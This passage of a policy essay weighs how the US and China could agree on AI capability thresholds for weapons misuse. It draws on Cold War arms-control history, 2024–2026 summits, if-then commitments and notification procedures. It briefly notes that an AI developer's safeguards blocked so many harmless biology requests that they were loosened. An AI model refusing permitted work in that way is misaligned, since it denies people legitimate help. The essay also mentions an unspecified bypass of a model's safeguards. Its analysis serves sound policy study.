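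The promise was only partly kept. Western aid programmes gave outsiders access to many of the former civilian sites, but Russian negotiators stalled on access to the military ones until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so other governments could not check that the cheating Russia had admitted to had stopped.

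### Why the 2001 protocol failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 their chairman had turned a 343-page draft full of unresolved disputes into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, countries would have declared certain facilities and accepted visits to some of them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no amendment could make it acceptable.

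Mahley's speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), makes an unusually full case against inspection. Only a limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients for chemical weapons, so inspectors can list the plants and visit them regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide useful, accurate or complete information, and that the visits could expose company secrets and American defences against biological attack.

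Most of the other negotiators disagreed. In the two days before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had supported the chairman's text, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the negotiations who said that the United States was the only country that did not support it. The delegates then could not agree even on a report of their work, because they were divided over whether to blame the United States.

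An inspection system can be useful without finding every violation, though Mahley was right that inspectors could never list every relevant laboratory. A government that hid weapons work at a declared site would have had to worry about visitors and staff who might talk to them. The protocol would probably have been weak against a state prepared to use undeclared sites, as the Soviet Union might have done, but it would still have added visits to what the BWC already offered. During the years of Soviet denials, members could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but neither step could force Moscow to let anyone in.

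### Comparing the two treaties

| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| **Was the limit measurable?** | Yes, within a known range of error | Only partly, because it depends on purpose |
| **Did both sides behave as if bound?** | Apparently, though occasional breaches are possible | No. The Soviet Union expanded its programme |
| **Did they add checking later?** | Yes, in 1990 | No. The protocol failed in 2001 |
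| **What did a false accusation cost?** | Years of distrust and delay | Innocent laboratories might have had to reveal secrets to clear their names |

Neither treaty had its own working verification system in the late 1970s, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why the Soviet Union apparently respected the first and broke the second. Two differences between the treaties probably mattered more. American instruments could detect any large nuclear test from across the world, so a Soviet leader considering regular 300-kiloton tests knew they would be noticed, but he could expect a biological programme to stay hidden for years, as it did. The Soviet military also gave up much less by keeping to 150 kilotons than it would have by closing dozens of biological weapons facilities.

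Accusations caused trouble under both treaties. The 1984 American statement said that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, which was true, and that it had "likely" broken the test limit, which was probably false. The wording reflected different levels of confidence, but the public could not check either charge. The second charge helped keep the test treaty unratified, which delayed the data exchange that could have corrected it. From 1949, Moscow also accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, and Leitenberg says that every one of these claims was fabricated. Both governments had therefore given the public some reason to discount their warnings, even when they were true.

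### Does the BWC prove that rivals can cooperate?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that the NPT and the BWC, both negotiated during the Cold War, show that hostile governments can work together. A sceptic could reply that the BWC shows the opposite, because one of the main states drafting it was expanding its own weapons programme during the negotiations.

Sceptics are right that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. Signing was a form of cooperation, but AI red lines need governments to comply as well. American restraint is not good evidence that the convention worked either, because the United States had renounced biological weapons before negotiations produced a text. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example because it provides for inspections, at least of members without nuclear weapons.

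The BWC still gave Britain and the United States a rule that they could hold Moscow to. Without it, Western governments could have objected to the programme but could not have called it illegal. When Yeltsin's officials confirmed the programme, they were therefore admitting a violation. But they did so 17 years after the treaty took effect, and only after a defector had talked and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so an AI agreement can't be counted on to work the same way.

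The campaign also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, and it wants any AI treaty to include verification. The chemical treaty supports its case much better than the BWC does, although the destruction figure excludes any stockpiles that states did not declare. The BWC is fair evidence that rivals can agree on what to forbid, but poor evidence that they will obey when cheating is valuable and easy to hide.

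### Where the comparison with AI fails

A threshold of 15 percentage points of uplift differs from the 150-kiloton limit because uplift has no single true value. It changes with the users, the tools they have and the exercise they attempt, whereas an explosion has one true yield, even if nobody can measure it exactly. Two governments would therefore have to agree on a test before they could debate whether a result exceeded the threshold.

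Finishing a powerful model also produces no signal that outsiders can detect. American seismologists argued about the size of Soviet nuclear tests, but they knew the tests had taken place. A government might never learn that a rival's strongest model existed. In this respect AI is much closer to the Soviet biological programme than to nuclear testing.

The joint tests of 1988 offer a better parallel. If an American institute measured an uplift of 18 points for an open-weight model and a Chinese institute measured 12 for the same model, they would learn that their methods could differ by about six points. They could then look for the cause before arguing about a model only one of them had tested. This would help with the kind of constant error that spoiled American estimates of Soviet yields.

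Copying the allowance for slight breaches would be riskier. A test of 160 kilotons instead of 150 did little harm, and the next one could be smaller. A developer that released an open-weight model slightly over the threshold could not take it back, because people would already have copies. An allowance could reasonably cover a late report or a small measurement error on a model the developer still controlled, but not the release of a model's weights.

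Another difference is that the test limit stayed at 150 kilotons, and kept the same meaning, for the 16 years it took to bring the treaty into force. An AI threshold tied to particular tests and tools could be out of date within a year or two.

Both treaties limited weapons that the two governments might want for themselves. A first AI threshold would mainly cover misuse by people outside government, so Washington and Beijing would have less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had under the BWC.

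## Getting governments to commit

A government can promise to respect an AI capability threshold before anyone can check its laboratories, much as the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1976 to observe the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests before ratifying the treaty that set it. The value of such a promise depends on whom it binds and the consequences of breaking it. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not announced a threshold for any kind of weapon.

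### What each form of commitment binds

The weakest form of commitment is a pair of parallel national statements, in which each government announces its own policy without making it conditional on the other's. Each policy binds only the government that announced it, and a new leader can drop it immediately. A government that drops its policy loses some credibility and gives its rival an excuse to do the same. But parallel statements need very little negotiation. Washington and Beijing could each publish the same definition of a biological threshold on the same day without signing anything.

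In a joint declaration, both governments sign the same text. This makes a breach more embarrassing, because neither can claim it meant something else, but a declaration normally has no legal force. The wording also matters. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hackers with the intent of helping its own companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and says neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A declaration about what a model can do would avoid that dispute over intent.

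An if-then commitment binds a developer or government before the named capability appears, so outsiders can later compare what was promised with what was done. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks damaging its reputation and perhaps losing staff who believed in the commitment. If the commitment is in national law, the company also risks fines. Two governments could each write the same commitment into their own law and enforce it against their own companies.

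A notification duty requires one government to tell the other when a certain event happens. If a government stays silent and the event later becomes public, its silence is hard to excuse, and the other government may respond by withholding its own warnings. However, the duty achieves little if nobody answers. Kimmel recounts that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

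A treaty is the strongest form of commitment. It binds a country in international law and stays in force when leaders change, unless the country withdraws. It can oblige governments to pass laws that bind their companies. A country caught breaking a treaty may face sanctions or lose the benefits of the agreement, and its rivals can call its conduct illegal. But the US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which could easily take longer than the threshold stays useful. Treaties also do little to deter a government that expects to keep its violation secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

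This ranking is rough, because an if-then commitment backed by fines may restrain a company much more than a treaty without inspectors restrains a state.

### Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He was concerned that a model could give would-be attackers the expert advice on chemical or biological weapons that most of them lack.

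He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. A model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests "substantial" could mean more than 10%. He assumes the person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that could not do both could not release or even keep the model. Karnofsky expects that in practice the developer would have to pause further work when tests showed a model getting close to the tripwire. He also suggests leaving a buffer, so that these duties apply before the model clearly reaches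 the tripwire.

Karnofsky's tripwire measures the overall chance of success, whereas the earlier sample threshold for novices measures uplift. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who finish a set of harmless exercises from 2% to 11%. It would cross a 10% tripwire, but its nine-point uplift would fall short of a 15-point threshold. The tripwire works better in this case, because more than five times as many people can do something dangerous. It would work worse if 12% of novices could finish without AI, because even a useless model would appear to cross it. His ideal experiment therefore includes a comparison group without the model.

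Governments can accept such a commitment even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. An official who expects them next year and one who expects none for decades can sign the same text, because the second official expects the commitment to require little beyond testing.

Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments would be enough in the long run, because companies would still race towards large profits. He imagined outside audits and formal standards starting within a year or two, and regulation soon afterwards. California and the EU have since introduced rules that require or ask developers to set thresholds, so his timetable was roughly right for domestic law. The United States and China have not exchanged any such commitment.

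He suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would free a developer from its promise if a competitor outside the system was close to building a more capable model. This would be risky between rivals. The United States and China cannot see each other's unreleased models, so either could use the clause on the basis of a rumour. They could make this harder by requiring a government to give notice and publish its reasons before any of its developers used the clause.

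### The statements of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons (quoted by Karnofsky). They promised to work on thresholds for severe risks and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

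This was a good start, because the governments named the user, the weapons and the kind of help, which is more than most diplomatic texts on AI do. They did not choose a baseline or a level of uplift, and the passage does not cover nuclear weapons. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement, so even finished thresholds would have left out one of the two leading AI powers.

The governments did not finish the thresholds. By the time of the Paris summit, Donald Trump was president, and his administration wanted to promote AI rather than restrain it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. The companies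 that made separate promises in Seoul did publish thresholds, so that summit had more effect on developers than on governments.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on this point. Their statement covers who may order a launch but does not limit the help that a model may give to someone who wants to build a bomb.

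*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two countries negotiated only the timing and setting of their joint statement. Each government already wanted humans in control, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. If this is right, the statement was two national policies announced together. The same method could work for terrorist misuse, where each government also has its own reasons to act.

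### The US-China talks of 2026

The statement on nuclear weapons followed a single official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not formally discuss the risks of AI again for two years.

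Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from people outside government, which is close to the purpose of a misuse threshold. Trump sounded less sure in a Fox News interview quoted by Geopolitechs, saying that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, although he did want some.

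Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but they took about four months to begin. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments had still signed nothing as of 19 September. Five days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

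Trade talks were a convenient place to begin because the officials were already meeting, but starting there could also make the dialogue fragile. Kimmel notes that China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A dispute over tariffs could similarly interrupt discussions about biological weapons.

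Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China kept the name "AI". The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

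The incident channel could become a notification duty, but the governments have not published its most important terms. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

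A capability threshold could provide one of the missing criteria. Each government could promise to notify the other when one of its developers found that a model had crossed the biological threshold. Both would be reluctant to reveal how capable their most secret models were, so the duty might at first cover only models that a developer planned to release.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and by early December no public report had confirmed that the round was held. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent had expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there without holding a separate round.

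Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not list any terms. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

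The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention a written text. An understanding between two leaders can still matter, but officials will struggle to apply it if each side remembers it differently.

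None of these statements or agreements contains a published threshold for biological, chemical or nuclear misuse:

| Occasion | What governments agreed | Weapons-related threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 (27 countries and the EU, without China) | AI help with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks | None, only a promise to develop thresholds |
| Lima, November 2024 (US and China) | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
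| Beijing, May 2026 (US and China) | To start an official dialogue on AI | None |
| Washington, September 2026 (US and China) | To set up an incident channel and continue the dialogue | None, and no public definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (US and China) | "Minimum guardrails" and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | None published |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

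### The treaties and the end-of-year deadline

Larger groups of countries have done no better. The 2026 NPT review conference failed even after negotiators had dropped AI from the draft. These conferences work by consensus, so a few governments can block any sentence. NPT members normally hold them every five years, so developers would release several generations of models before the next one could agree a nuclear threshold.

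The BWC's members have a better opportunity. A working group has spent four years preparing recommendations for the treaty's review conference in 2027. In August its delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, including how often it would report. If the members set it up, it could give them regular advice about AI. The group had only five negotiating days left after the August session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and its final session is due to open on 7 December 2026. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover risks from AI.

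The delegates remained divided over transfers of biological materials, technology and expertise. Some governments want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers that could help someone make a weapon. An AI threshold would probably revive this dispute. If American and Chinese companies withheld their best biological models from everyone except approved laboratories, countries without such models could reasonably ask how their scientists would get access. Even a successful session in December would only produce recommendations for 2027 and would not limit any model.

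The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set the most ambitious deadline, the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed the campaign when it began in September 2025, but with less than four weeks left, governments have not agreed on any red lines. The deadline helped attract attention, but no government supported it. The campaign also asked for a lot at once by calling for red lines that were both clear and verifiable. Governments could agree on a clear definition now, but they do not yet have the access and methods needed for verification.

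### How much to ask for

Kimmel asked 13 experts which topics the United States and China should discuss. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial Track II dialogues. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, both for the chance of meaningful progress and for their importance in reducing serious risks.

Several weapons topics led when he combined the two ratings, including the risk that models could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, biosecurity controls on models, risks from groups outside government, and nuclear risk. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. A topic could score well overall because it was very important, even if they expected the talks to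 fail.

The poll was small, and Kimmel found the participants mainly through his own professional contacts. All the former officials were American, so the poll is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. It is still useful because it found that people with long experience of failed negotiations and people who worry most about AI agreed that cooperation on these issues was worth having. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group that shares inexpensive information and moving to closer cooperation later. He thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term.

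MacCarthy and Schonander want even less from the official talks. They would have technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, including the risk that AI makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create. Neither side would make its actions conditional on the other's. The two sides might discuss red lines once they had built some trust, but the talks should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms".

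There are good reasons to be cautious about negotiating. If China suspects that safety talks are a disguised attempt to hold back its industry, it will send diplomats to complain about chips, as it did in 2024. An exchange between experts could begin immediately and would survive a disappointing summit more easily than a negotiation.

But they go too far in ruling out shared norms, since two teams can exchange testing methods for years and still disagree about which result is dangerous. They also think the United States should not use the talks to press China to restrict open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attack on its competitiveness and Washington encourages such models itself. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a threshold that never affected the release of one would do little about the models that terrorists could most easily use.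 Karnofsky considers a narrower rule, under which developers could release the weights of any model that had not reached the tripwire, but no others. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

Others want firm limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes the two governments can define red lines in areas including biosecurity and misuse by people outside government. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A that goes much further, envisaging declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty would ban the largest training runs.

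An exchange of information leaves each government free to ignore what it learns, as advocates of a binding agreement rightly argue. But the broader proposals for such an agreement would tie a limit on biological misuse to a much harder dispute about who may build the most powerful AI. Some of the Chinese experts whom AI Safety China surveyed would also resist these proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers to focus on narrow issues where China and the United States clearly share the risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept a risk-assessment system that the United States alone had defined.

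A biological threshold could be a compromise between these positions. Experts from both countries would write it together, and each government would then announce it as national policy and promise to notify the other when a model crossed it. MacCarthy and Schonander could accept much of this, because each government would still act independently, as in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Treaty advocates would get a definition they could later try to make binding.

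### Lewis's case that negotiation is premature

James Lewis doubts that governments are ready to negotiate at all. In his CEPA commentary, he argues that Cold War agreements grew out of a shared fear. Leaders in Washington and Moscow remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them how a nuclear war might start. He sees no comparable fear of AI. China has expressed concern about AI weapons but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development.

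Lewis also suspects Beijing might enter negotiations to hold back the United States. In earlier talks on conventional weapons, he says, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

This warning is serious because American models are ahead and would probably cross a fixed threshold first. But the leading American developers already take extra precautions at about this level, so the agreement would change little for them. Chinese developers would have to change more, because they publish the weights of most of their models and cannot recall them afterwards. Beijing might therefore have more reason than Washington to call the threshold one-sided. Lewis was also writing before Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue. Bessent and Xiao have since both described the spread of dangerous capabilities to people outside government as a problem for the two countries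 to discuss. Their concern is much weaker than the fear that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a limited agreement may not require as much.

Lewis also objects that controls on biology tend to hurt legitimate work. Early proposals to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, which use similar equipment. Governments that cannot tell medicine production from weapons production may also do real damage when they try to stop the weapons. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons.

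A capability threshold would impose duties on a few AI developers, not on breweries. Biologists would still face some disruption, as they did when Anthropic's safeguards blocked so many harmless requests that the company loosened them. Negotiators could reduce this disruption by letting vetted laboratories keep their access. They should also say that crossing a threshold is not evidence that anyone is making a weapon, so that no government draws that conclusion from a test result, as Washington did from the soil samples.

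Lewis adds that biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. These drawbacks give most governments good reason to avoid such weapons, but they may not stop a terrorist who accepts the danger. Contaminated letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. Lewis would rather amend existing agreements than write a new one for AI. That would give the rules more legal authority, but after four years of work the BWC's members still have not settled their recommendations.

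### Dodge and Hochberg's case against any agreement

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject AI arms control altogether. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle part of their article, from ideas one of them had developed in conversation with it.

Opponents argue mainly that an agreement would bind only the United States, because American courts enforce treaties while the Chinese Communist Party decides whether Chinese companies obey them. They say China is also behind in advanced models and the chips to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it secretly carried on. Nobody could reliably detect this, they argue, because the same model can write a legal brief and help design a protein, so inspectors would have nothing to count.

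Dodge and Hochberg do not think that better monitoring would solve the problem. The victors of the First World War knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but lacked the political will to respond. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the programme that Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes, and Dodge and Hochberg fear that international AI governance would spread dangerous knowledge in the same way.

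They conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny its adversaries advanced chips, chip-making tools, software and expertise. They cite estimates that control over these supplies could last five to ten years. The great advantage of this policy is that the United States needs no promise from China.

The argument is strongest against an agreement that would limit how powerful each country's AI can become. The Soviet biological programme also supports it. A threshold is unlikely to reveal or stop a secret Chinese weapons project.

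It is much weaker against a threshold for terrorist misuse, because export controls cannot prevent such misuse. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report that Western companies began offering an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek within days or weeks of its release. A terrorist could download the next such model as easily as a company could. American export controls might delay that model, though Dodge and Hochberg also report that restricted chips and services have reached Chinese users. Once a Chinese developer has built a dangerous model, Beijing is in a far better position than Washington to stop its release.

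Unequal enforcement also matters less if the United States promises only what it would want its companies to do anyway. If American developers would keep their safeguards even without an agreement, the United States loses little if China cheats, and terrorists have fewer unguarded models to use if China complies. The United States could still lose if it trusted the agreement too much and spent less on screening DNA orders or detecting outbreaks, so it should plan those defences as though some developers will ignore the threshold.

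Governments can also pursue both export controls and talks. McGuire wants tighter controls on technology exports to China and still supports cooperation on AI safety. The former officials who spoke to Chow expect Washington to learn about Beijing's weaknesses through talks, a benefit that should appeal to people who share Dodge and Hochberg's view of China.

Their warning about Atoms for Peace deserves more attention than people who favour talks will probably give it. Bessent wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but the other side could learn something about weapons from a detailed test for biological misuse. The negotiators should exchange only harmless exercises and general methods, and weapons specialists in each government should check the material before it leaves the country.

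## Acting on a crossing and revising the threshold

An agreement should settle in advance whom the developer tells when a model reaches the threshold, how quickly, what the developer restricts, and who may lift the restriction. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to work most of this out during a dispute over two models.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the examples it had seen involved software flaws, not weapons. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)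 explains. Access returned on 1 July.

Even the end of the restriction set no clear precedent. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard no other developer could prepare for. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Predictable rules would help rival governments as well as companies. Beijing could not tell from the June order whether Washington had found a real danger or just wanted to keep foreigners out.

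### The first few days

A developer should tell its own government within about a day of finding that a model has reached the threshold, even if it has not finished testing the model's safeguards. That government could then have a week to tell the other government. The notice can be short, covering which threshold the model reached, whether the public can use it, what restrictions apply and whom to call. It should not describe the model's dangerous answers.

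The restriction should start immediately and be as narrow as safety allows. If the model is unreleased, the developer holds it back. If customers already use it through the company's servers, blocking requests about dual-use biology may be enough, and most customers would keep a working product. The national institute that judges crossings could lift the restriction once the developer showed that its safeguards worked. The institute should answer a request to lift the restriction within a set time, perhaps 30 days, because without a deadline companies have a good reason not to test thoroughly for crossings.

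The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up may not cover a notice that a model has crossed a threshold. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, Elmgren and Koh propose a design for such a channel. They define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model that reaches a threshold in a laboratory has not yet endangered anyone, so the crossing may not count as an incident, although the theft of that model by a terrorist group would. But Elmgren and Koh also want the two sides to use the channel for regular exchanges between emergencies, and notices of crossings would fit well there.

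### Panjabi's triggers

In October 2026, Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, argued for deciding such things early. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when he heard that a dangerous virus had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would show that a pandemic might be starting. Records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

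He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and pairs three triggers with actions:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence, or has an automated laboratory run it | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace the results |
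| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers and automated laboratories screen more orders and customers |

Panjabi's triggers are signs that AI is helping people get from knowledge to physical work, not just answering dangerous questions. Such signs are a better guide to danger than a test score. The second trigger would also give governments evidence from outside the AI company, since a DNA supplier could notice it.

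The actions are less convincing as responses, because most of them have to be in place before the trigger. For example, nobody can trace a sequence to an AI tool unless the tool marked it. Panjabi also leaves open how large a reduction in experience counts as "substantial", whom to tell abroad and when a restriction should end. But his proposal is more definite than the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that Donald Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed on 6 October. Panjabi objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

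### What a limited release can do

A developer that reaches a threshold can still let a few organisations use the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, though because of cybersecurity rather than weapons. Herzog and colleagues recount that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in software. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company gave it to selected partners so that the software industry had time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a report on a model it wasn't selling.

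This approach suits software because the partners can use the model to find flaws and then fix them. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Selected laboratories could use a powerful model to work on vaccines or detection, but protecting the public would take much longer, and a list of the weaknesses they found could help an attacker.

Governments would therefore have to do more in a weapons-related case. They would have to vet the laboratories that keep access, since a company cannot see intelligence files, and help protect the stored model from foreign spies. For nuclear weapons, only government scientists could judge which answers were dangerous. Governments would also have to use the delay created by a restriction to strengthen defences outside the model. Panjabi says that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not moved since January, so the United States might waste much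 of that delay.

A rival would also want to know that the restriction did not depend on one company's goodwill. The US government can already put a lot of pressure on AI companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the US system of pre-release review as nominally voluntary. A promise to Beijing would be stronger if a law specified who could order a restriction and on what evidence.

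### The three-month lead

Restricting a closed model is much less useful once anyone can download an equally capable one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models open to the public. Raschka took Kimi's score on an index of general ability and identified the first public closed model to match it, Claude Fable 5.1.

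Suppose Fable 5.1 had reached a biological threshold and Anthropic had withheld it from 1 September, its public release date according to Raschka. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so the restriction would have gained 64 days. If Anthropic had spent two weeks confirming the result and the two governments had spent another two weeks deciding what to do, they would have had about five weeks left to prepare.

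Closed models' lead over open-weight models varies. Raschka found that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Companies may reach a given capability level before releasing a model, which would give them more warning. None of these figures measures help with weapons, and an open-weight model could match a closed one on general tests but be better or worse at biology.

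An agreement could lengthen the lead over open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lead would grow from about three months to about six if Chinese developers withheld the weights of any model over the threshold and no third country had an open-weight model stronger than Ergo. It would grow further if American developers also withheld such weights. The agreement would have to require developers to run the test before releasing weights. It would only delay the problem, since a developer in another country would eventually publish an equally capable model.

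### A suspected breach without inspectors

Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 15 percentage points. A Chinese developer reports 12 points for a new open-weight model and releases it. An American institute downloads the model and measures 20, but cannot visit the developer or see its records.

The American government should start with a private query that includes its own figures and asks for a reply within, say, two weeks. A standing dialogue would be a better place to send it than the incident channel. Elmgren and Koh are right to want accusations and intelligence kept out of that channel, because officials may stop answering an emergency line if every call could be a complaint. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing dialogue in which the two governments would agree on definitions, share information and consult after an incident.

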